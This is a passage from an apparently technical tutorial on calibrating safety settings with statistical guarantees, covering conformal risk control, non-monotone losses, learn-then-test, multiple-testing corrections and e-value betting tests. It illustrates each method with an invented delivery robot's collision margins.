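With 999 missions and B = 1, the risk would lie between 0.8% and 1%. The width of this range is the sum of two terms, each equal to B/(n + 1). The first arises because B replaces a loss that is usually smaller. The second arises because the average loss falls in steps, and a single mission can lower it by up to B/n at once, which can take it past the target.

For the 0-or-1 loss of split conformal prediction, the gap is at most 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the factor of 2 is needed for general losses, but their example seems to contain a counting error. In its simplest version, each loss falls from 1 to 1/2 and then to 0 at random settings, and the target is just under 2/(n + 1). The rule allows one calibration episode with a loss of 1/2, so it stops at the second-largest of the n settings at which the losses reach 0. A new episode still has a loss of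 1/2 there with probability 2/(n + 1). The risk is therefore 1/(n + 1) and the gap is about the same, so the example does not show that the larger gap can occur.

The robot in the example does not meet the conditions for this lower bound. When an engineer tests only six margins, every change in loss appears at one of those six values. The gap between the target and the true risk can then be wider, because the procedure has to jump from 0.4 m to 0.5 m even if 0.42 m would be enough. Testing more margins would narrow the gap but require more runs.

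The 2022 paper tested the procedure on four tasks, repeating each test on 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test cases.

| Task | Loss | n | Target | Mean risk | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding gut polyps in images | Share of the polyp's pixels missed | 1,000 | 10% | 9.87% | 1.14 points |
| Listing the kinds of object in a photograph | Share of the kinds missed | 4,000 | 10% | 9.96% | 0.52 points |
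| Placing an image in a tree of categories | Distance from the true category | 30,000 | 5% | 4.99% | 0.11 points |
| Answering factual questions | Shortfall in word overlap with a correct answer | 2,500 | 30% | 29.96% | 1.50 points |

The polyp experiment pooled images from five public datasets and tuned the score above which an existing segmentation model counts a pixel as polyp. The mean risk across splits was 9.87%, between the 10% target and the lower limit of 9.80% that the formula gives for 1,000 cases. With a standard deviation of 1.14 points, many individual splits had a risk above 10%, although part of that scatter comes from the test sets, which had only 781 images.

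These experiments confirm the theorem when its main assumption is guaranteed to hold, because randomly splitting one pool makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable. They show that the procedure leaves little of the risk budget unused, but they do not test whether a model calibrated on these five datasets would meet its target at another hospital. In all four experiments, the setting also changes only a model's output, so a more cautious setting cannot increase the loss, whereas it can when a robot takes a detour.

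### When the loss rises with caution

If the loss can increase as the system becomes more cautious, the last step of the proof fails, because the procedure can choose a setting that is more cautious than the oracle setting but causes more harm. In an example that Angelopoulos and colleagues designed to be hard for the procedure, every setting except the fallback causes harm with the same probability p, independently of the others, and the fallback causes none.

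Suppose an engineer has 99 calibration missions, a target of 5%, and settings that each cause a collision in 10% of missions. A setting passes if it causes at most four collisions during calibration. Each has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and the procedure needs only one to pass. With six settings, usually none passes, and the expected loss is about 1.4%. With 27 settings the expected loss is just over 5%, and with 100 it is 9.2%. As the collision rate approaches 1 and the number of settings grows, the expected loss approaches the maximum loss, B.

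When the loss never rises with caution, calibration missions that happen to be easy at one setting are at least as easy at every more cautious one, so extra settings do not add independent chances of a lucky result. Real margins fall between this case and one where the losses at different settings are independent. A robot behaves much the same at 0.50 m and 0.51 m, so including the second setting adds little chance of a lucky result, whereas losses at settings that send it down different streets are closer to independent.

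### The monotone envelope

The usual fix for a non-monotone loss is to replace each episode's loss with its monotone envelope, L̃_i(λ), which is the maximum of L_i(λ′) over all λ′ ≥ λ. The envelope never increases as the system becomes more cautious, and it is never below the original loss. Running conformal risk control on the envelope therefore bounds the expected value of both, provided the fallback still meets its condition.

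The invented example shows this drawback if its planner is changed to swerve into cyclists when the margin is 0.8 m. Five missions that had no collisions at any margin then each have one at 0.8 m and at no other margin.

| Setting | Missions with a collision | Missions counted by the envelope | Corrected average of the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 0.8 m | 7 | 7 | 0.8% |
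| 0.6 m | 4 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 m | 7 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 m | 9 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 m | 14 | 19 | 2.0% |

At a target of 1%, the envelope leads to a margin of 0.6 m instead of 0.4 m, because it counts the five swerving missions at every margin below 0.8 m, even though the robot does not swerve at those margins. If the engineer had noticed the swerving on development missions and removed 0.8 m from the candidates before calibration, the envelope would have counted none of the five. Removing it after seeing the calibration results would invalidate the proof.

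A less conservative version takes the envelope of the average loss rather than of each episode's loss. In the example, the average at 0.4 m is higher than at any larger margin, so this version still picks 0.4 m. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove only that its risk falls to α or below as n goes to infinity, and they leave open whether this bound holds for a fixed number of cases.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* measured how conservative the envelope is on an object detector. The loss combines the share of objects missed with a penalty for reporting more than three, so lowering the detector's threshold can reduce or increase it. With 2,500 calibration images and a target of 0.33, the detector reported an average of 5.1 objects per image under the ordinary procedure and 12.6 under the envelope of each image's loss. The test risk was above the target in about 48% of 3,000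 random splits for the ordinary procedure and 2% for the envelope. The 48% does not by itself show a violation, because when the average risk is close to the target, nearly half the splits will often be above it.

### Accepting a bounded excess

Two papers from 2026 leave the loss as it is and calculate how far the risk can exceed the target. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* assumes that the engineer compares m settings on independent missions from one distribution. The expected loss is then at most α + D, where

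D = B·√(log(2m)/(2n)) + B/(2·√(2n·log(2m))).

The excess shrinks with the square root of n and grows only slowly with the number of settings. With 10,000 cases and B = 1, it is 1.78 percentage points for 100 settings and 1.92 for 200. The fallback's loss has to be at most α only on average, whereas the original theorem requires this in every episode. This helps when a robot's fallback is to stop, since stopping occasionally leads to a collision.

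To restore the original target, the engineer runs the procedure at α − D, which requires the fallback's average loss to be at most α − D too. In the object-detection test, this version exceeded the target in about 1% of splits and reported 8.7 objects per image, fewer than the envelope. But the fallback's measured risk was about 0.32 and α − D is about 0.29, so the condition for an exact guarantee appears to fail there. The good result is therefore evidence about that dataset only.

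For rare harm, the excess is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With the robot's six margins, its fallback and 999 missions, D is 4.3 percentage points, so a target of 1% becomes a guarantee of 5.3%. Lowering the target can't compensate until D falls below 1%, which takes about 18,700 missions. The formula depends on the range of the loss, not on how often the loss is nonzero, though the paper also develops versions that use the variance. A better proof for the same procedure could not remove the excess in general, because the paper constructs distributions for which the ordinary procedure exceeds the target by order √(log m/n).

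The second paper, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, relates the excess to the stability of the procedure. It compares two ways of choosing a setting for n + 1 episodes. A reference procedure uses all of them, and its average loss on them is the benchmark. The actual procedure leaves out one episode, chooses a setting from the other n, and is evaluated by its loss on the omitted episode. Averaged over all n + 1 choices of omitted episode, this loss exceeds the benchmark by some amount β in expectation. By exchangeability, the risk on a new episode is at most the reference procedure's risk plus β. When the loss never rises with caution, the second and third steps of the original proof show that β is zero.

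For general losses bounded by 1 on a grid of settings, the paper shows that β is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. This result assumes independent missions from one distribution and a fallback with zero loss. For the robot's seven settings and 999 missions, the formula gives an excess of 6.5 points, which is larger than the 4.3 points above.

The excess shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n, if each episode's loss changes by at most K per unit of λ, and the average loss crosses α with a slope of at least s and does not come close to α at any less cautious setting. Removing one episode then moves the crossing point by at most 1/(s(n + 1)), so the excess is at most K/(s(n + 1)).

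A collision indicator jumps from 1 to 0, so it does not qualify. A smoother loss, such as one based on impact speed, might qualify, but the average loss curve is flat when harm is rare. In the robot's table, the average loss falls by half a percentage point between 0.3 m and 0.4 m, a slope of 0.05 per metre. If a single mission's loss could fall from 1 to 0 over 10 cm, K would be 10 per metre and the excess with 999 missions could be 20 percentage points, so the faster rate helps only when n is very large.

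The paper's most useful application is to systems that could meet a target simply by declining most missions, like the planner for damaged robots. To control the share of accepted missions that go wrong, the engineer can set the loss to 1 for an accepted mission that goes wrong, 0 for one that goes right and α for a declined mission. The average loss is then at most α exactly when at most a share α of accepted missions go wrong. Declining a mission that would have gone right raises the loss from 0 to α, so the loss can rise as the system becomes more cautious.

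For a system that acts only above a confidence threshold, the excess is at most 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K′]/(n + 1). Here K′ is the largest number of places the threshold moves, in the ranking of cases by confidence, when one case is removed. With 999 cases and a target α of 1%, each place adds about 0.2 percentage points to the bound. The paper argues that K′ is small when the system's confidence ranks its cases well, but it can be large when the error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the ranking.

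Since these bounds are often loose, the paper estimates β by the bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the calibration cases and recomputes the difference on each. An image classifier that could abstain had an estimated β of 0.006 with 1,000 images and a target accuracy of 90%. The ordinary procedure gave an accuracy just below 90%, and tightening the target by β raised it to just above. In a polyp task with 500 images, β was only 0.00007 and the correction made no visible difference. The paper does not prove that the bootstrap estimate is valid, leaving that to future work. The missing proof matters for rare harm, since resampling nine collisions can only repeat or omit those nine.

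### Spending the unused part of the budget

In October 2026, Bai and Ramdas, in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, addressed the opposite problem, that the ordinary procedure is often more cautious than its guarantee requires. They keep the original condition that more caution never increases the loss, and start from an exact test of whether a procedure is valid. The test takes any n + 1 cases, leaves out each in turn, runs the procedure on the other n, and records the loss on the case left out. A procedure that ignores the order of its data keeps the expected loss at or below α for all exchangeable data if and only if these n + 1 losses never add up to more than (n + 1)α. The test cannot be relaxed, because the data might be a random shuffle of exactly the cases that exceed this limit.

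Adding one harmless mission to the robot's 999 makes 1,000, so a 1% target allows 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 collisions. Whichever mission the engineer leaves out, the procedure picks 0.4 m, and the left-out mission has a collision in nine of the 1,000 cases, one fewer than the target allows.

Their method, recertification, divides the leftover budget equally among the n + 1 cases and lets the setting become less cautious as long as no possible next case would exceed its share. They illustrate it with two kinds of cases, high and low. At a setting λ between 0 and 1, a high case has loss 1 − λ and a low case has loss (1 − λ)/2. The example has two calibration cases and a target of 1/2. Suppose both cases are low.

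1. Ordinary conformal risk control, with B = 1, picks λ = 1/2. A known refinement replaces B with the highest loss any case could have at the setting in question, here 1 − λ, and picks 1/4.
2. Suppose the next case is high. Left out, it has a loss of 3/4 at the setting of 1/4. If a low case is left out instead, the refined procedure sees one high and one low case, picks 2/5, and the low case has a loss of 3/10.
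3. The three losses add up to 1.35, against a budget of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. The leftover 0.15 gives each case an extra 0.05.
4. The high case's loss may therefore rise from 0.75 to 0.80, which allows λ = 1/5. A low next case would allow any setting, so the new choice is 1/5.

Repeating the steps from the new procedure lowers the setting further, towards 1/8. Each round keeps the guarantee and gives a setting no more cautious than the last. If each loss is a convex function of a setting that can take any value in an interval, the rounds converge to a procedure that no other valid procedure can improve on everywhere.

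Bai and Ramdas tested the method on CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes grouped into 20 families of five. Depending on its confidence, the classifier named one class, a family or all 100 classes, and the loss grew with the distance from the true class in this hierarchy. With 50 calibration images and a target risk of 15%, the ordinary procedure averaged a test risk of 14.21% and 10.77 named classes over 300 random splits. After one round of the method, the averages were 14.28% and 10.59, and after 500 rounds they were 14.95% and 8.92. The first 50 rounds produced at least 95% of the gain in every setting they tried.

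Another of their experiments shows how the correction term can take up nearly all of a small risk target. The system answered at the same level of detail for every image, the target was 2%, and there were again 50 calibration images. The term B/(n + 1) was 1/51, or 1.96%, so the average calibration loss had to be almost zero. The ordinary procedure had a risk of 0.044% and named 99.5 of the 100 classes on average. Replacing B with the highest possible loss at each setting raised the risk to 1.96% and cut the average to 78 classes, and recertification then gave no further improvement.

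These gains make a system more useful but not safer. The guarantee stays at α while the true risk rises towards it, so a developer who recertifies gives up a safety margin that the ordinary procedure left by accident. The gains also shrink as the calibration set grows, because under the conditions for the lower bound the ordinary procedure leaves at most 2B/(n + 1) unused, or 0.2 percentage points with 999 missions. The engineer must know every loss the next case could have at every setting, and the computation needed can rise steeply with the number of rounds. In the CIFAR-100 test at 15%, 500 rounds took about 138 milliseconds per image.

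For the robot's collision indicator, recertification with equal shares would change nothing. Moving from 0.4 m to 0.3 m could raise the loss of the next mission from 0 to 1, and no mission's share of the leftover budget can exceed the target of 0.01. In their experiments, Bai and Ramdas handle such jumps by having the system choose randomly between two levels of detail. The robot could also drive a small fraction of its missions at 0.3 m, but its developer would have to explain to a regulator why it sometimes passes closer to people than it needs to.

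## Selecting safe settings by multiple hypothesis testing

Conformal risk control picked a margin of 0.4 m for the delivery robot, although nine of the 999 calibration missions at that margin ended in a collision. A robot with a true risk of 1.1%, above the 1% target, would have nine or fewer collisions in about a third of such calibration sets. Learn-then-test treats every margin as unsafe until the data show otherwise, so it requires stronger evidence.

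### The procedure and its proof

The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*. The name describes two stages of work. An engineer first trains a model, and then uses separate data to test different settings for running it. The second stage goes like this:

1. Fix a list of candidate settings before looking at any calibration outcome. For the robot, these are the six margins.
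2. For each setting λ, state the null hypothesis that R(λ) > α, meaning that the setting is unsafe.
3. From the calibration losses, compute a p-value for each null hypothesis. A small p-value means that an unsafe setting would rarely do so well.
4. Pass the p-values to a procedure that controls the family-wise error rate at δ, so that the probability of rejecting even one true null hypothesis is at most δ. The settings whose null hypotheses it rejects form the certified set.
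5. Deploy any setting in the certified set.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting, including the one the engineer deploys, has a risk of at most α. This is because the certified set contains an unsafe setting only if the procedure rejected a true null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most δ.

The argument holds however the engineer chooses within the certified set, so the engineer can reuse the calibration data to do so. If three margins pass, the engineer can compare their delivery times on the same 999 missions and pick the margin with the shortest.

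The loss may also vary with λ in any way, because each setting has its own test. However, the calibration missions must be independent draws from the distribution of missions in service, a stronger condition than the exchangeability that conformal risk control needs.

### P-values for risk

A p-value is a number computed from the data that is rarely small when the null hypothesis, that the setting is unsafe, is true. If the setting is unsafe, the probability that p ≤ u is at most u for every u between 0 and 1. Rejecting the null hypothesis whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore certifies a given unsafe setting at most 5% of the time.

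When the loss is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the p-value comes straight from the binomial distribution. If k of the n missions at a setting ended in a collision, then

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k),

the probability of k or fewer collisions in n missions when each has a collision with probability exactly α. A setting with a higher risk would have so few collisions even less often, so the formula is valid for every unsafe setting. With 999 missions and a target of 1%, four collisions give p ≈ 0.029 and five give p ≈ 0.067. A single test at δ = 5% therefore tolerates at most four.

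Losses that can take values between 0 and 1, such as a severity-weighted loss, need an inequality that holds for any distribution on that range. (If the ceiling B is not 1, the engineer divides both the loss and the target by B.) Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value, the smaller of two bounds. With R̂ as the average calibration loss, the bounds are

exp(−n · h(min(R̂, α), α)) and e · P(Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂⌉),

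where h(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far an average of a lies from b. The second bound is the binomial p-value with the total loss rounded up to a whole number and the result multiplied by e, about 2.7. That factor is the price of allowing fractional losses, so for a plain collision indicator the exact binomial is better.

| Margin | Collisions, out of 999 | Exact binomial p-value | Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value |
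|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0012 |
| 0.8 m | 2 | 0.0027 | 0.0073 |
| 0.6 m | 4 | 0.029 | 0.078 |
| 0.5 m | 7 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 m | 9 | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 m | 14 | 0.92 | 1 |

The margin that conformal risk control chose, 0.4 m, has a p-value of 0.46, which is no evidence of safety by this standard.

A poor choice of inequality can make learn-then-test useless for rare harms. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in their tutorial *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, begin with a simpler p-value, exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when R̂ is below α and 1 otherwise. With a target α of 1%, 999 missions without a collision would give a p-value of 0.82. The p-value is this high because the formula allows for losses as variable as a coin toss, while a loss that is almost always zero varies far less. The tutorial's appendix recommends binomial and variance-sensitive versions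 instead.

### Sharing one failure allowance among several tests

Running several tests, each at level δ, raises the chance that at least one unsafe setting passes by luck. Farzaneh and Simeone give the example of 50 independent tests at 1% each, where the chance of at least one false rejection is about 39.5%.

They also measured the effect on 12 versions of a classifier for pictures of clothing, with a target error rate of 20% and δ = 20%. Over 100 random splits of the data, the version with the lowest calibration error exceeded the target in 53% of splits, while the version chosen by learn-then-test exceeded it in 3%. The size of this gap is puzzling, because in the one run they print in full, with 10,000 calibration images, both rules choose the same version, whose error rate of 16% is well below the target.

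The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of N settings at level δ/N. Each unsafe setting then passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the probability that any passes is at most δ. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other, which matters here because all six margins are tested on the same 999 missions. For the robot at δ = 5%, a margin passes if its p-value is at most 0.0083. The margins of 1.0 m and 0.8 m pass, and 0.6 m fails.

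Bonferroni has an advantage when the target may still change. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which sets confidence thresholds for image classifiers, divides the failure allowance among the candidate thresholds and computes an upper bound on the risk at each one. All the bounds hold together with probability at least 95%, so the method can check them against two targets without further tests. With this method, the robot's bounds would be about 0.9% at 0.8 m and 1.2% at 0.6 m. If the regulator decided afterwards that 1.2% was acceptable, the engineer could use 0.6 m.

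Fixed-sequence testing uses the full level δ for every test instead of dividing it among the settings. The engineer orders the settings, starting with the one most likely to be safe, tests them in turn, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the order passes its test. Because that test has level δ, the probability of any false certification is at most δ, however long the list.

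For the robot, the natural order is from the widest margin to the narrowest. The first three p-values (0.0005, 0.0027 and 0.029) are below 0.05 and the fourth (0.22) is not, so the procedure certifies margins of 1.0 m, 0.8 m and 0.6 m and then stops. The engineer would normally deploy 0.6 m, the least cautious of the three. With Hoeffding-Bentkus p-values, 0.6 m fails the test, so the engineer would normally deploy 0.8 m instead.

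*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) treats the choices of inequality and correction as separate decisions. In the robot's case, using the weaker option for either one raises the margin from 0.6 m to 0.8 m. Using the weaker option for both also gives 0.8 m, but the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value at that margin, 0.0073, is barely under the Bonferroni threshold.

Fixed-sequence testing also works in the example where conformal risk control exceeded its 5% target because it had many independent settings to choose from, each with a 10% risk. At δ = 5%, a setting passes only if it has at most one collision in the 99 missions. The first setting in the list passes with probability 0.035%, and if it fails, the others are not tested.

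### Why the order must come from elsewhere

Engineers may base the order on physical reasoning, development missions or expert opinion, but not on the calibration data. If all six margins had a risk just above 1% and their collisions were independent, the first margin in an order fixed beforehand would pass with a probability of about 2.9%. If the engineer sorted the margins by their calibration collisions, the one with the fewest would come first, and it would pass with a probability of about 16%. The robot's real margins fail on many of the same missions, so the probability of passing an unsafe margin would rise less, but the proof would no longer bound it by δ.

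A bad testing order is still valid if it was fixed in advance, though it may certify few settings. The planner that swerves into cyclists at 0.8 m had one collision at 1.0 m, seven at 0.8 m and four at 0.6 m. Testing that starts from the widest margin stops at 0.8 m and never reaches 0.6 m, which would have passed.

Sequential graphical testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues adopt from earlier work on multiple testing, lets the engineer divide δ among several settings. Arrows between settings show where a setting's share goes if it is certified. The procedure tests each setting at its current share, redistributes the share of any setting it certifies, and stops when it can certify no more. Fixed-sequence testing is the special case in which the first setting starts with all of δ and each certified setting transfers all of it to the next.

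For the swerving planner, suppose the engineer had seen some trouble at 0.8 m in development but was unsure about it. The graph could start with all 5% on the 1.0 m margin, with arrows sending 40% of that to 0.8 m and 60% to 0.6 m. After 1.0 m passes, 0.8 m is tested at a threshold of 0.02 and fails with p = 0.22, while 0.6 m is tested at 0.03 and passes with p = 0.029. The certified set then contains 1.0 m and 0.6 m but not 0.8 m. With an even split, the threshold for 0.6 m would have been 0.025, and it would have failed. The engineer has to guess at details like this split before seeing the calibration outcomes.

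Angelopoulos and colleagues found in experiments that fixed-sequence testing certified much less cautious settings than Bonferroni. Bonferroni's actual error rate is usually far below δ, whereas that of fixed-sequence testing reaches δ if the p-value of the first unsafe setting is uniformly distributed.

### Two hazards at once

A robot that keeps a wide margin waits more often, sometimes in front of a door that people need. The engineer may want to limit both collisions and blocked exits to 1% of missions each. The null hypothesis for a margin is now that at least one of the two risks is above its target. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the larger of the two hazards' p-values is a valid p-value for this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, at least one hazard's risk is above its target. The larger p-value can be below u only if that hazard's own p-value is below u, which has probability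 at most u. The engineer therefore doesn't have to divide δ between the hazards.

The counts of blocked exits below are invented, like the collisions.

| Margin | Collisions | Blocked exits | p-value, collisions | p-value, blocked exits | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1 | 12 | 0.0005 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 m | 2 | 6 | 0.0027 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 m | 4 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 m | 7 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
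| 0.4 m | 9 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.0005 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 m | 14 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.0005 | 0.92 |

Only 0.6 m has a p-value below 0.05 for both hazards. Conformal risk control has no direct way to find this setting, because with several losses it picks the most cautious setting that any of them requires, and here more caution makes one of the losses worse. Learn-then-test can certify 0.6 m, but only if the engineer tests it first. If testing starts at 1.0 m, the procedure stops there because that setting fails the test for blocked exits. The Bonferroni correction certifies nothing, since the p-value of 0.029 for 0.6 m is above the corrected threshold of 0.0083.

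### Settings with several dimensions

Learn-then-test can tune other parameters along with the margin. Angelopoulos and colleagues adjusted three thresholds of an object detector together to limit the share of objects it missed, the error in the outlines it drew and the error in the categories it assigned. Each threshold mainly affects one of these rates but can change all three. A setting can be any combination of parameter values, and the proof is the same.

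A robot with six margins, five top speeds and ten braking thresholds has 300 combinations of settings, and running each through 999 missions takes about 300,000 simulations. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.00017, which at a target of 1% means no collisions in the 999 missions. Fixed-sequence testing needs an order chosen in advance, and it is hard to say whether a fast robot with a wide margin is safer than a slow one with a narrow margin.

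Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to find an order. They had a language-processing model with three ways of saving computation: stopping after fewer layers, dropping parts of the input text, and switching off some of its attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. Applied to the robot, their method works as follows:

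1. Split the calibration missions at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, search for the combinations that no other combination beats on every measure, including measures without a target, such as delivery time. These form the Pareto frontier. Standard optimisation methods can search for it without trying every combination.
3. Still on the first part, compute the larger p-value for each combination on the frontier, and sort the combinations from the smallest to the largest.
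4. Run fixed-sequence testing in that order on the second part, and deploy the certified combination that does best on the measures without a target.

The ordering was chosen without using the second part of the data, so the proof for fixed-sequence testing applies unchanged. A poor search on the first part can reduce performance but does not affect the guarantee.

Splitting the data greatly reduces the test's power when harm is rare. If 500 of the robot's 999 missions are left for testing, a combination with one collision passes at p ≈ 0.040, and one with two collisions fails at p ≈ 0.12. On the full set, a combination could pass with up to four collisions. An engineer with plenty of development missions can use those for the search instead and keep the whole calibration set for the tests.

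Farzaneh and Simeone describe a refinement that replaces the single order with a graph. The method uses the first part of the data, and any prior opinion, to estimate which combinations are more reliable than others, and then tests along several paths in parallel. In their example, the settings were 100 instructions for a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. The graph method found shorter instructions that met the error target than either Pareto testing or plain learn-then-test did.

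However, the graph method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe settings in the certified set. This guarantee is weaker than the family-wise one and poorly suited to a safety claim. If δ = 10% and the method certifies 50 settings, up to five of them may be unsafe on average. An engineer who then deploys the fastest of the 50 is probably choosing one of the least cautious, which tend to be the unsafe ones. Under family-wise control, the guarantee holds whichever certified setting the engineer chooses.

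### When no setting passes

Sometimes the procedure certifies no settings, and the guarantee then holds trivially. Zecchin, Park and Simeone (2024) point out in *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* that a procedure that never certified any settings would satisfy any error limit, so they also measure how many of the truly reliable settings a procedure finds.

An empty certified set means that the data did not provide enough evidence of safety, but it is not evidence that the settings are unsafe. A margin with a true risk of 0.7% is safe at a 1% target, but it has four or fewer collisions in 999 missions only about 17% of the time, so the test would usually fail to certify it. With a target of 0.2%, even a collision-free record gives a p-value of 0.135, so no margin could pass at δ = 5%.

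The same limit applies to the severity-weighted loss. Conformal risk control accepted a margin of 0.3 m at a target of 0.2%, but the Hoeffding-Bentkus p-value for that margin is 0.19. Both results are correct, because 999 missions are enough to bound the average risk over calibration sets but not to show with 95% confidence that this margin's risk is below 0.2%.

The engineer decides what the system does next. *ShiftGuard* returns "not certified", accepts no images, and reports the error rate as undefined rather than zero. This is worth copying in a safety case, because a zero in a table would look like an excellent result. If the robot's fallback were stopping on the spot instead of staying in the depot, the engineer could put that fallback first in the sequence and test it like any other setting.

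If the engineer responds to an empty result by collecting another 999 missions and testing again, with δ = 5% both times, the chance of certifying something unsafe in at least one attempt can be nearly 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the engineer has to plan for two attempts and give each 2.5%, and at that level four collisions are too many to certify a setting. Adding 100 missions to the first 999 and recomputing the p-value also raises the chance of a false certification, because the decision to continue depended on the data.

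### Evidence that can accumulate

Most of the recent improvements to learn-then-test remove this restriction by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It then reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, so an engineer testing at δ = 5% can reject the hypothesis when the e-value reaches 20. *Conformal Calibration* (2025), an article on wireless networks, explains the idea with a roulette wheel. If a player makes money on average, the wheel is not fair, and the player's winnings measure the evidence against fairness.

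Here the bet is against the claim that a margin is unsafe. The engineer starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each mission by

1 + μ(α − L),

where L is the mission's loss and μ is a stake between 0 and 1/(1 − α), fixed before the mission's outcome is known. If the true risk is above α, each factor has an expected value below 1 and the wealth tends to shrink. A result called Ville's inequality says that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is then at most δ. The engineer can therefore look after every mission, and stop or continue at will.

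With a target of 1% and a stake of 0.6, each mission without a collision multiplies the wealth by 1.006 and each collision multiplies it by 0.406. After the 999 missions, the wealth is about 159 at 1.0 m, 64 at 0.8 m, 10.4 at 0.6 m and 0.7 at 0.5 m. Fixed-sequence testing with a threshold of 20 would certify 1.0 m and 0.8 m, but not 0.6 m, which the exact binomial test accepted. E-values are therefore weaker than the exact binomial test on a set of missions fixed in advance.

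They can save missions, though. At 1.0 m the wealth reaches 20 after at most 653 missions, so the engineer could have stopped then. At 0.6 m the engineer can keep testing, and if collisions continued at the same rate, the wealth would reach 20 after about 1,270 missions.

Zecchin and colleagues build a procedure, adaptive learn-then-test, on this property. After each round, it can use the results so far to choose which settings to test next, and it stops once it has certified enough of them. P-values do not allow this, because their guarantee assumes that the testing plan does not depend on the data. They report that the procedure matches the performance of learn-then-test in a fraction of the testing rounds, on tasks that included choosing a control policy trained on recorded data. Each test of such a policy is a run in the real environment, where a bad policy can do damage.

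Farzaneh and Simeone measured the saving in a simulated wireless network with 20 candidate settings and one simulated episode per round. Their procedure usually tested the uncertified setting with the highest wealth so far and otherwise picked one at random. It needed about 335 rounds with family-wise control, or about 150 with control of the false discovery rate, to find half as many of the reliable settings as random testing found in 2,000. The random testing also used e-values and Bonferroni thresholds or their equivalent. Exact p-values in a sensible fixed order would be a stronger baseline, so an engineer may gain less from the adaptive procedure for a robot whose margins have a natural order.

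*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) continues the testing during deployment to decide when a language model should answer and when it should abstain. The method updates an e-value for each confidence threshold as results come in and always uses the most permissive certified threshold, or abstains if there is none. The guarantee holds at every moment, but certification requires more evidence. The method divides δ among the thresholds and again among successive periods of testing. Period j gets a share proportional to 1/j², so the total never exceeds δ, however many periods there are. With six settings and δ = 5%, certifying a setting in the first period would require a wealth of about 197 instead of 20, and after 999 missions even the robot's 1.0 m margin would fall short. Using the most permissive threshold also assumes that every threshold more cautious than a safe one is safe too, which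 is not guaranteed for a robot's margins.

Other papers develop sharper tests for a fixed dataset, mainly by exploiting low variance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) compared upper bounds on an error rate whose true value was 10%, using 200 cases and δ = 5%. The average bound was 18.7% for Hoeffding's inequality, 15.6% for a betting method and 14.3% for the exact binomial. For a collision indicator, the newer methods therefore offer no improvement over the binomial test unless the engineer wants to stop early.

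Variance-sensitive bounds can help when the loss takes intermediate values. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows that such a bound is tighter than Hoeffding's when the variance of the losses is below a limit, which approaches 1/4 as the number of cases grows. The variance of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/4, so with enough data the condition is nearly always met. Given enough data, the paper's betting test certifies every setting whose true risk is below the target.

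For the severity-weighted loss at 0.3 m and the 0.2% target, betting with a stake of 1 gives a wealth of about 6.8, equivalent to a p-value of 0.15, compared with 0.19 from Hoeffding-Bentkus. Even zero loss on all 999 missions would have given 0.135, so no choice of inequality could have certified the margin with that many missions.

When an engineer runs a betting test on stored data, the order of the missions can change the result, because a stake that adapts to earlier results gives different winnings in different orders. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* shuffles the cases independently of the data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* fixes 22 orders in advance and uses the one with the lowest wealth, which prevents anyone from picking a favorable order afterwards but makes the test more conservative.

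## What each guarantee says about the one system that is deployed

With the same 999 missions and the same 1% target, conformal risk control gave the delivery robot a margin of 0.4 m and learn-then-test gave it 0.6 m. The two procedures disagree because they make different promises about the realised risk, which is the true risk of the setting that one particular calibration set led to. If λ̂ is that setting, the promises are

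- conformal risk control: E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α,
- learn-then-test: P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

A different set of 999 calibration missions might have led to a different margin, so R(λ̂) depends on the calibration set. Conformal risk control bounds the average of R(λ̂) over all possible calibration sets, while learn-then-test bounds R(λ̂) itself for all but a share δ of them.

A company that calibrates once and then runs a fleet for a year draws only one calibration set. Over a million missions, the fleet has about 10,000 collisions if the realised risk is 1%, and about 15,000 if an easy calibration set led to a margin with a risk of 1.5%. Driving more missions does not average this error out, because every robot uses the same margin. Snell and Griffiths borrow an example from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which an astronaut leaving for Mars cares about the reliability of the vehicle he is in, not the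 average reliability of an imaginary population of vehicles.

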